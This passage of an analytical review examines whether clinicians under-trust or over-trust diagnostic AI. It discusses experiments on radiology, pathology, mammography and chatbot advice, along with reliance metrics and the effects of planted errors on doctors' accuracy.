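An ideal user has b = 1 and d = 1, and uses a likelihood ratio that accounts for what they have already seen. If b is larger than d, the user gives the AI too much weight relative to their own reading, which the researchers call automation bias. If b is smaller than d, the user gives the AI too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect.

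In the best-fitting version of the model, b, the weight on the AI's prediction, was 0.26, and d, the weight on the radiologist's own estimate, was 0.88. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, and the AI's prediction is nine times as likely in patients who have the condition as in those who do not. If both weights were 1, the odds would rise from 0.25 to 2.25, a probability of 69%. With the estimated weights, the AI's prediction multiplies the odds by less than two instead of by nine, and the radiologist ends at only 34%.

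This is the best quantitative support for the under-trust view, but it measures the radiologists' reliance on the AI, and their stated attitudes were much more favorable. In a survey at the end of the experiment, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice. Apparently, many radiologists gave its predictions little weight despite thinking well of it.

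The exact weights also depend on the formula used to estimate them. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 Americans to estimate the chance that a person in a photograph was over 21, before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. On average, people moved only 7 percentage points towards the recommendation, but they moved furthest when it contradicted an opinion they held strongly. The log-odds formula implies that strongly held opinions should move least, and two other rules fitted the answers better. Agarwal and colleagues did test a less restrictive version of their model and found that it implied similar decisions. Even so, 0.26 is better read as "much too little" than as a precise measurement.

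### Counting the same evidence twice

Automation neglect cannot explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists perform worse. Someone who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if neglect were the radiologists' only error (with d equal to 1, close to the estimated 0.88), any decision the AI changed would become the one an ideal user would make. Such radiologists would therefore have gained from the AI, though less than they could have.

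The harm comes from a second error, which the researchers call signal dependence neglect. Radiologists behaved as if the AI's prediction were independent of what they had already seen, although both relied on the same X-ray and so shared much of their evidence.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and puts the chance at 50%, while the AI gives 30%. The AI's score also reflects the shadow. If the AI usually gives a higher score when a shadow like this one is a sign of disease, then 30% is mildly reassuring, and the radiologist should go below 50%. A radiologist who ignores this overlap would compare the 30% only with the 10% base rate and treat it as evidence of disease, worth multiplying the odds by almost four. With the estimated weights applied, that radiologist would raise the estimate from 50% to 59%.

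Real radiologists behaved similarly, raising their estimates on average when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, although an ideal user would have lowered them. The researchers also grouped the readings by how ignoring the overlap would affect the AI's evidence, then measured how the AI changed the radiologists' average error on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in error with the AI |
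|---|---|---|
| Evidence points the right way and is not exaggerated | 25.1% | 9.5 points lower |
| Evidence points the right way but is exaggerated | 52.4% | 3.2 points higher |
| Evidence points the wrong way | 22.5% | 4.2 points higher |

Weighted by their shares, the gain and the losses almost cancel out, which is why the average hardly moved.

The theoretical paper *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) finds that a user who combines their own evidence with the AI's perfectly is always at least as accurate as the user or the AI alone. If the user combines the evidence imperfectly, the best option may be the pair, the unaided user or the AI alone, depending on how capable the AI is and how much its evidence overlaps with the user's.

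It therefore seems doubtful that more trust alone would solve the problem. In the bottom row of the table, a radiologist who gave the AI more weight would move further in the wrong direction. Automation neglect may even have protected radiologists from some of the harm from double counting. In a model that assumed radiologists allowed fully for the overlap, the AI's weight was 0.53 instead of 0.26. That still counts as neglect, but the model fitted the data much worse.

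### Dividing the work instead of sharing it

Agarwal and colleagues then asked who should read each X-ray, given how radiologists actually behave. In their scheme, the AI scores every image first. The score determines whether the AI decides alone, a radiologist decides without seeing the score, or a radiologist decides after seeing it. The best policy minimises the cost of wrong decisions plus the cost of radiologists' time, which they put at $10 a patient.

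For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide nearly all cases if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis is extremely costly, radiologists should read 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The policy with the fewest costly errors would also save about $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient, compared with having them read every case alone. Few cases should go to a radiologist with AI assistance, which is how hospitals generally use such software today. But if radiologists used the AI's predictions ideally, AI-assisted reading would become common once a missed diagnosis cost more than $100, although the AI would still decide 21% of cases alone when a missed diagnosis cost $10,000.

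The proposal shares the under-trust view's premise that the AI deserves more influence than radiologists give it, but it provides that influence by taking some cases away from them, not by persuading them to trust the AI more. It also covers one condition at a time, whereas a real X-ray can show several. Radiologists who knew that the AI had already removed the easy cases might also read the remaining ones differently.

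### Six experiments with a second opinion

Automation neglect would matter less if it were limited to chest X-rays. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) pooled six experiments with more than 300 medical professionals. Twelve radiologists read knee MRI scans, seven orthopaedic specialists looked for fractures in spinal X-rays, 21 participants interpreted heart tracings, and 274 took part in three studies of endoscopy, in which doctors examine the gut with a camera. Each participant first gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the AI's advice, then gave a final answer and a new rating.

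Cabitza and colleagues sort each judgement into one of eight patterns. Each pattern has three digits, for the first answer, the advice and the final answer, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

| Pattern | First answer | Advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Right | Right | Right | Kept a shared right answer |
| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | Abandoned a shared right answer |
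| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | Rejected bad advice |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Adopted bad advice (misuse) |
| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | Adopted good advice |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected good advice (disuse) |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Found the right answer without help |
| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Ended with a wrong answer |

When advice contradicted their first answer, clinicians in the six experiments switched to the advice 28% of the time ("deference") and kept their first answer 72% of the time ("determination"). Accuracy still rose by 3.5 percentage points in the pooled analysis, although the paper's abstract gives 2 points.

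Determination is good when the advice is wrong, so the researchers also calculated two measures of bias. If N is the number of all judgements and N100 the number with pattern 100, and so on, then:

Automation bias = log of [N100 ÷ (N − N100)] ÷ [N101 ÷ (N − N101)]

Self-anchoring bias = log of [N010 ÷ (N − N010)] ÷ [N011 ÷ (N − N011)]

The first is negative when clinicians reject bad advice more often than they adopt it, and the second is positive when they reject good advice more often than they adopt it. The paper's table gives pooled values of −1.50 and 0.70, but its text gives −1.83 and 0.56 without explaining the difference.

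These logarithms are hard to interpret, but they convert roughly into relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). When each pattern makes up a small part of all judgements, the terms with N nearly cancel, and automation bias is close to the logarithm of N100 ÷ N101. RSR is N101 ÷ (N100 + N101), which equals 1 ÷ (1 + N100 ÷ N101). The same reasoning gives RAIR from self-anchoring bias:

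RSR ≈ 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.50) = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.22) = 82%

RAIR ≈ 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.70) = 1 ÷ (1 + 2.01) = 33%

According to the values in the text, clinicians let the AI correct them in 36% of the cases where it could have fixed a mistake, and resisted it in 86% of the cases where it could have misled them. The approximation slightly exaggerates the gap between the two measures but doesn't change the overall pattern.

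Cabitza and colleagues conclude that automation bias was negligible and that disuse is the more common and more consequential problem. The pooled figures support the second conclusion better than the first. An RSR of 82% means clinicians gave up a right answer in nearly one in five of the cases where the AI wrongly contradicted it, and few hospitals would call that negligible. Results also varied widely between settings. By the same conversion, RAIR was about 14% for the knee scans and almost 80% for the spinal X-rays, though only seven people read the X-rays and they saw just 12 images.

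The paper's headline score of 28% for "appropriate reliance" should carry less weight, because it depends partly on changes in confidence. It does not mean that clinicians handled the advice badly in nearly three-quarters of cases. A shared right answer (pattern 111) counts as a success only if the clinician's confidence rose, and a shared wrong answer only if it fell. A doctor who was right, saw the AI agree and remained just as sure therefore counts as a failure, even if they were already at the top of the six-point confidence scale. The AI contradicted the first answer in 27% of cases, so a clinician who handled all those disagreements perfectly and never changed their confidence in the other cases would score about 27%, which is "poor" on the researchers' scale.

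### Head scans and prostate scans

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, compared the two failures directly. They asked 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees from 10 countries to look for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each participant saw every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's result, and once with both the result and the AI's findings marked on the image.

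Rejecting correct advice harmed diagnostic performance more than accepting incorrect advice did. Participants tended to reject correct advice when they were very uncertain, which is surprising because unsure doctors have the most to gain from help. Marked images reduced the problem, particularly on difficult scans that did contain a bleed. The advice did not save reading time.

The participants' average age was 28.5, so the group was much less experienced than a typical radiology department. More experience might make under-trust worse. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites work by Jussupow and colleagues in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Novices were more easily misled by incorrect advice.

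Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, had eight practising radiologists each read 75 prostate MRI scans. Biopsies had established which patients had significant cancer. The radiologists gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. They were right in 63.2% of readings on their own and 66.2% with the AI, while the AI alone was right in 69.3%.

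The paper's appendix gives the counts behind these averages. In 181 of the 600 readings, the radiologist and the AI disagreed at first.

| | Radiologist switched | Radiologist kept first answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 29 | 80 | 109 |
| Radiologist was right | 8 | 64 | 72 |

RAIR was therefore 29 ÷ 109, or 27%, and RSR was 64 ÷ 72, or 89%. The radiologists ended up right in 93 of the 181 disagreements. If they had copied the AI every time, they would have been right in 109.

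These rates are uncertain because there were only eight radiologists, and across all 75 scans the AI's lead over the assisted radiologists was not statistically significant. A majority vote of the eight, after they had seen the AI's advice, was right for 73.3% of patients, better than the AI alone. Few hospitals could have eight radiologists read each scan, but the result shows that the radiologists had useful knowledge the AI lacked, which would have been lost if they had copied its answers.

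### Simulated advice and older software

A sceptic could say that clinicians resisted the systems' advice because the systems did not deserve more trust. In most of their experiments, Cabitza and colleagues simulated an AI that was right about 80% of the time instead of using a working diagnostic system. Real software tends to fail on particular kinds of image, and simulated errors may be easier or harder to spot. If they were easier, the experiments would overstate RSR. However, Chen and colleagues used a real AI and found much the same balance between RAIR and RSR, so simulation is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

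The software's age is a more serious concern. Agarwal and colleagues used a model from 2019, and doctors' habits with an old image classifier may not carry over to a modern chatbot that can explain its answers. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested newer software with 101 American generalist physicians, who wrote treatment plans for real cases that other doctors had sent to specialists for advice. The physicians could use no AI for some cases, GPT-5.4 for others, and any resource they liked for the rest. Panels of specialists had already rated the possible actions in each case as helpful or harmful.

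Access to AI improved physicians' plans, but they still scored below those of leading language models working alone. The physicians often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. Had they included those actions, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and the AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues with a similar result. Doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

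Physicians gain more from newer software but still leave some of its potential benefit unused. It is less clear that distrust is the reason. Wu and colleagues give credit for listing every appropriate action, so a physician may lose points by omitting a good suggestion that seems too obvious to write down, or by leaving it out because the plan is already long enough. When physicians used the AI, they exchanged fewer than two messages with it on average, which may reflect haste as much as doubt.

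### Telling clinicians how accurate the system is

Clinicians can hardly calibrate their trust in a system without knowing how well it performs. If the participants in these experiments did not know this, their caution would be sensible.

Before their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues gave the radiologists the AI's accuracy on various conditions, a comparison with other radiologists, and 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions. The radiologists had to answer questions about the instructions correctly before starting. They still showed automation neglect, and a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. In the photograph experiment by Kovach and colleagues, half the participants learned how accurate the AI was, but they updated their opinions in the same general pattern as the others.

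At least a month after the first round, Chen and colleagues showed each radiologist how accurate the radiologist had been alone, how accurate the AI had been, and how often the radiologist had been right to switch diagnoses. The radiologists had to answer a question about these figures before reading 100 scans, this time with the AI's diagnosis on screen from the start. They agreed with the AI slightly more often, in 78.4% of readings compared with 75.5% before. But their accuracy on the 50 scans that appeared in both rounds did not change significantly (64.7%, compared with 65.7% in the first round). Their average trust rating fell from 3 to 2.5 out of 5 despite this feedback.

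Lack of information therefore cannot be the main cause of disuse in these experiments. But clinicians may learn much less from a table of statistics than from months of working with a system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the scans that the software flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. If those flags were mostly right, short experiments exaggerate a reluctance that fades with use. But the rejection rate could have fallen either because radiologists had learned to accept correct flags or because they had stopped checking incorrect ones.

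### More chances to reject good advice than bad

An accurate system gives its users more chances to err by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice. This could explain why Gaube and colleagues found under-reliance more harmful than over-reliance.

In the prostate study, radiologists kept 80 wrong answers that the system's advice would have corrected, and switched from a right answer to a wrong one 8 times. They had only one and a half times as many chances to make the first mistake as the second, so the difference in opportunity cannot explain the ten-to-one ratio. They rejected 73% of the advice that would have corrected them and accepted 11% of the advice that would have misled them. In the six experiments by Cabitza and colleagues, the equivalent rates were roughly 67% and 18%. Clinicians in both studies strongly favoured their own first answers.

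Whether this preference for one's own answer amounts to under-trust depends on whether the AI is more accurate than the clinician. In the prostate study, radiologists who kept their first answer against the AI's advice were right only 44% of the time, so they would have done better to accept the AI's answer more often. In two of the six experiments that Cabitza and colleagues pooled, the one on spinal X-rays and one of those on endoscopy, the AI was less accurate than the average participant, which makes the preference easier to defend.

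Radiologists can have an even clearer reason to resist the software when they read emergency head scans. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, AI-assisted radiologists identified 98.91% of bleeds and raised a false alarm in 0.17% of patients without a bleed. The software alone identified 95.91% and raised a false alarm in 12.65%. A radiologist in those hospitals who was sure a scan was clear would usually be right to dismiss the flag. But the software had detected all 12 of the bleeds that these radiologists missed.

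## The case that clinicians over-trust diagnostic systems

Hospitals count on clinicians to catch the mistakes that diagnostic software makes. *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Bias in Radiology* (2026), a conference poster, calls this a key assumption in radiology, where the American regulator has cleared more than 1,000 AI algorithms. People who think clinicians trust the software too much believe that they accept many of the mistakes they should catch, and that good average results can hide this because most of the software's advice is right. Researchers test this by showing clinicians wrong advice, often with errors the researchers planted, and counting how many follow it.

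### Marks on mammograms and misread heart tracings

Computer-aided detection, or CAD, was an early aid for reading mammograms. The software marked features that might be cancer so that radiologists would not overlook them. American clinics adopted it at scale. Years later, studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to show the benefit that its supporters had assumed, as the breast radiologist Pesapane recalls in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*

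*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a population-scale comparison in which the AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. If readers had ignored a poor aid, their accuracy would have stayed the same. CAD's marks may therefore have misled them, although the clinics that bought CAD could also have differed from the others in ways that affected accuracy.

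In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) used data from a British trial to study how CAD's errors affected its users. A standard analysis of the trial had shown no overall effect on detection. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, a closer analysis found gains and losses that the average had hidden, and these varied with the reader's ability and the difficulty of the case.

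Doctors in ordinary practice have also accepted a machine's errors. Most electrocardiographs, which record the heart's electrical activity, print a computer's interpretation along with the tracing. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 patients in Swedish primary care whom the computer had diagnosed with one of these rhythm disorders. The computer was wrong about 89 of them. Doctors left 36 of these errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received blood thinners they did not need.

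These errors occurred in real patient care, so they are a useful check on experiments that used planted errors. But the researchers worked backwards from patient records and could not tell whether some of the 36 doctors would have made the same mistake reading the tracing without the computer.

### Planted errors in mammogram readings

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) reports the best-known experiment. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

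| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. Wrong suggestions made all three groups less accurate, but the very experienced radiologists still gave more than twice as many correct grades as the inexperienced ones. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that can send a healthy woman for further tests.

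A smaller experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, found a weaker effect. Pesapane's team had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with an AI system, after secretly shifting 30% of its recommendations by one category. The radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1% of readings when they saw it before making a decision. When they judged the mammogram first, they switched from a correct answer to the wrong advice in 33.9%. Showing them heatmaps of what had influenced the AI roughly halved both rates. The two least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice more often than the two most experienced (41.7% against 30.0% when the advice came first), but with groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

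The radiology poster pooled five studies of mammograms, chest X-rays and MRI scans and reported an odds ratio of 4.89 (95% confidence interval 2.14 to 11.18). The ratio appears to compare the odds of a correct reading when the AI was right with the odds when it was wrong. If so, radiologists who were right 80% of the time with correct advice would be right about 45% of the time with incorrect advice. The interval is wide and there were only five studies, but radiologists followed wrong advice at high rates in all five.

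### Cancers the software left unmarked

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) chose 60 mammograms that included 14 cancers a commercial AI system had missed and 14 false alarms it had raised. Ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read all 60 without AI and again six weeks later with it, while cameras tracked their eyes.

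On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. A typical reader found ten of the 14 cancers when working alone but only five or six when the software left them unmarked. On the false alarms, however, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% with the AI.

The second result is hard to explain as blind obedience to the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI had placed three marks. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without the AI, but only two did with the AI. The AI's marks had low suspicion scores, from 10% to 35%, which may have reassured the readers. If so, the readers over-trusted the system when it gave no mark or a low score, and readily dismissed its weak alarms.

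Readers may instead have become more reluctant to recall women by the second round, which would reduce both the cancers they found and their false alarms, whatever the software marked. A comparison group that read the mammograms twice without AI could have tested this. The eye-tracking offers some support for automation bias, since readers fixed their gaze on the missed cancers less often when they had the AI. But the rate fell only from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations a second, which seems too small to explain why the number of cancers detected fell by nearly half. Readers probably also interpreted what they saw differently.

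### Advice that patients' recoveries contradicted

Clinicians who accept a system's error might still correct it after seeing how their patients fare. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. The physicians imagined treating a rare disease with a new drug. An AI system had labelled half of the 60 fictitious patients highly sensitive to the drug and the other half less sensitive. The physicians saw the patients one at a time, decided whether to treat each one, and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

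The labels were useless because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug did nothing. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

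| | Patients with the "highly sensitive" label | Patients with the "less sensitive" label | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians gave the drug more often to patients with the "highly sensitive" label and went on believing that it worked better for those patients. In the second, they also believed that a useless drug worked.

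The physicians' own choices made the error in the first experiment easy to miss. At the average treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover and only 14 of the others, so the labels would seem correct. But the difference arose because more of the first group got an effective drug. To detect the error, a physician had to compare only treated patients, 70% of whom recovered in each group. Treatment choices could not have hidden the error in the second experiment, because about 21 of 30 patients recovered in each group whatever the physicians did.

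It is less clear that trust in AI was responsible. In the first experiment, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels more closely than other physicians did. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among members of the public in an earlier study, without explicitly saying that the labels came from an AI. Perhaps any official-looking label would have the same effect. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an older experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people had written all of the advice, but the researchers attributed some of it to an AI. Wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy whichever source they believed it came from. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a readiness to take advice from anyone.

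### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, conventional resources or both. Half of the physicians received the chatbot's advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

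Three doctors scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with advice containing planted errors, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, physicians named the correct diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with bad advice. Most of them therefore resisted the errors in most cases, but the training fell far short of fully protecting them.

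### Why clinicians adopt wrong advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two general reasons why people follow a machine's errors: they overlook signs that something is wrong, or they believe the machine's judgement is better than their own. Researchers have also proposed more specific causes, and Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) examined several in *Stuck on Suggestions*, using one experiment on pathology, the study of tissue under the microscope.

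Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour. The experts judged every image alone and then, two weeks later, with a working AI system that made real errors on about half of the images. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

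The AI improved the estimates on average. Without a countdown, the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, and with one it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one common type of genetic test. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted judgements, experts moved their estimate across that threshold to agree with the AI. In 29 of those cases they corrected a mistake, and in the other 38 they abandoned a correct judgement.

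The paper's automation bias rate of 7% comes from those 38 reversals. The rate is a share of all judgements, so experts must have adopted more than 7% of the misleading advice. Some of the 38 reversals may be due to inconsistency, since an expert who puts a sample at 27% one week might well put it at 23% two weeks later without any help. Rosbach and colleagues concluded that automation bias was not the main bias in their experiment, because the experts were generally reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first estimates.

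#### Anchoring

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to start from it and adjust too little. A pathologist who sees "40%" on the screen may look for reasons to go lower and stop at 33%, even though they would have estimated 20% from the image alone.

In the pathology experiment, experts' final estimates were weighted 0.44 towards the AI's figure and 0.55 towards their own earlier one. Averaging is the best way to combine two equally good, independent estimates, so these weights alone do not show a bias. Stronger evidence of bias is that the experts still moved towards the AI's figure, though less, when it was inaccurate.

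If anchoring is the cause, it should matter whether the advice comes before or after the clinician's own judgement. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more when they saw a language model's recommendation and explanation first. But in Pesapane's experiment, the order made almost no difference.

#### Saved effort

Checking advice takes time and attention. If the advice is usually right, most checks change nothing, and people gradually learn to skip them. They notice no problem until the advice is wrong. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that explained automation bias in this way, as a result of how people divide limited attention. People were especially likely to skip the check when they had a lot to think about.

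Clinicians are probably more tempted to accept a system's output unchecked when checking is harder, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research that supports this. It would also fit the results from the English screening readers. A reader can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at one spot, but has to search the whole image to check that an unmarked mammogram is normal, and the software seemed to have done that search already.

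#### Time pressure

Time pressure should make clinicians rely on advice more, because they have less time to check it. The pathologists did rely on it more under time pressure: the average weight they gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it.

In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, participants relied more on automation under a ten-second countdown, but they did not abandon correct judgements more often. They did so 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The resulting errors averaged 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, so Rosbach and colleagues concluded that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent. With 19 cases on each side and errors that varied widely, that difference in severity could easily be due to chance. The overall increase in reliance is a firmer result. However, a ten-second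 countdown is an odd substitute for a long worklist, and some earlier experiments outside medicine found that people relied on automation less when time was short.

#### Inexperience

Beginners have seen fewer cases, so they are less likely to notice that a suggestion does not fit. They also have less reason to prefer their own opinion. The mammogram results by experience level fit this account, as does the finding that the pathologists relied on the AI less the longer they had worked.

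The pattern does not hold everywhere. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), which summarises a review of 45 studies, reports that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI, though results were inconsistent. The English readers who missed so many unmarked cancers had a median of 14 years' experience. The physicians who believed the worthless labels had worked for more than ten years on average and made the same errors as the public.

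Inexperienced clinicians also tend to have the most to gain from these systems. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a paper on finding collapsed lungs, cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved most with AI. Telling junior doctors to be wary of the software would protect them from its errors, but it might also deprive them of help that benefits them more than anyone else.

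#### Doubt about one's own reading

Lee and Moray proposed in 1992 that people follow a machine when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. A doctor might therefore follow a mediocre system because a difficult case has lowered the doctor's own confidence. The pathologists who had been more confident when working alone did rely on the AI slightly less, though the effect was only borderline significant.

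Very uncertain participants in the head-scan experiment by Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues tended to reject correct advice rather than defer to it. People may also follow advice they doubt. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, participants relied too much on bad advice, accepting half of the wrong recommendations even though they trusted them less than the right ones. The paper suggests that people may accept a recommendation because it sounds plausible, saves effort or is hard to verify.

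Advice can also remove doubt that a clinician should feel. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when a decision aid suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one, but their confidence did not vary with the aid's accuracy. A clinician who feels equally sure in both situations has no doubt to prompt them to recheck the diagnosis.

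### What a fall in accuracy can prove

A doctor who gives a system's advice exactly as much weight as it deserves will still do worse when the advice is wrong, unless they can spot every error. A fall in accuracy under wrong advice therefore shows that clinicians miss some errors, but not that they trust the system too much on average.

The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how much this matters. The suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. Weighting the results in that proportion, inexperienced radiologists graded about 62% correctly:

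0.7 × 79.7% + 0.3 × 19.8% = 61.7%

The same calculation gives about 71% for the very experienced radiologists. A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%, which is higher than the inexperienced radiologists scored, even though they are the standard example of over-trust.

The radiologists might also have scored higher by ignoring the AI. Dratsch and colleagues did not have them read without it, as Diagnostic Imaging's *New study AI bias and mammography assessment* points out, so nobody knows how they would have done alone. The trial by Qazi and colleagues has the same gap. It compared good advice with partly bad advice, so some of the difference could come from physicians losing useful advice rather than being misled by the errors.

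Experiments that record a judgement before the advice can separate the two. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. At those rates, the feedback would do more harm than good only if the AI were wrong more than 74% of the time:

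13.4 ÷ (13.4 + 4.8) = 0.74

Students lost 9.6 points to wrong feedback and gained 13.0 from right feedback, so their break-even point was lower, at 58%. Any system a hospital would consider buying should beat both figures, although the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful.

The English mammogram study does compare readers with and without AI, and readers using AI found far fewer of the cancers it left unmarked. But those cancers were selected because the AI had missed them. Judging whether readers relied on the AI too much overall would require weighing this loss against any gain on the cancers it found, in the proportions that occur in real screening.

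### Whether participants had reason to believe the advice

Physicians in an experiment may assume that the researchers would not give them a broken system. Vinas and colleagues did not tell participants whether anyone had tested the AI, and they acknowledge that the physicians probably assumed someone had validated it. Dratsch and colleagues gave participants more reason to trust their system by making its first ten suggestions correct. Following such a system at first is sensible, and a critic could say that these experiments mainly show that researchers can deceive doctors.

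Clinicians can have good reasons for over-trusting a system. In a working hospital, they have cause to assume that somebody has checked the software, because a regulator cleared it and their employer bought it. If that assumption leads them to accept the system's errors, patients are still harmed, but the remedy changes because the fault would lie with whoever gave clinicians a false impression of the system.

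Warnings about a system's errors may need to be forceful to reduce over-reliance. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* describes three experiments in which participants searched for targets with a computer's help. In the first, telling participants beforehand about the drawbacks of relying on the computer did not reduce over-reliance. A stronger warning with fuller instructions did reduce it in the second, and had a similar effect in the third, where targets were rarer. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had spent 20 hours learning about AI and its flaws, so they probably knew the chatbot could be wrong.

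### Frequent errors and rare ones

Researchers usually plant errors in these experiments much more often than real systems make them. The advice was wrong for 30% of mammograms in the experiments by Dratsch and Pesapane, and for half of the cases in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. Pesapane's team says that the error rate in its experiment was far above that of a system in clinical use, and that its results do not estimate how often bias occurs in real screening. The gap may be smaller for language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed studies of clinicians working with these models and found factual error rates of about 26% to 36% in documentation, although writing notes is a different task from making a diagnosis.

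When a system makes more errors, clinicians adopt more of them, but not necessarily a larger share of them. The share could even fall, because people who keep seeing mistakes have a reason to keep checking. Those who worry about over-trust therefore reply that users are least ready to catch rare errors. When software is right 99 times in 100, almost every check finds nothing wrong, and the user may have stopped checking by the time an error appears.

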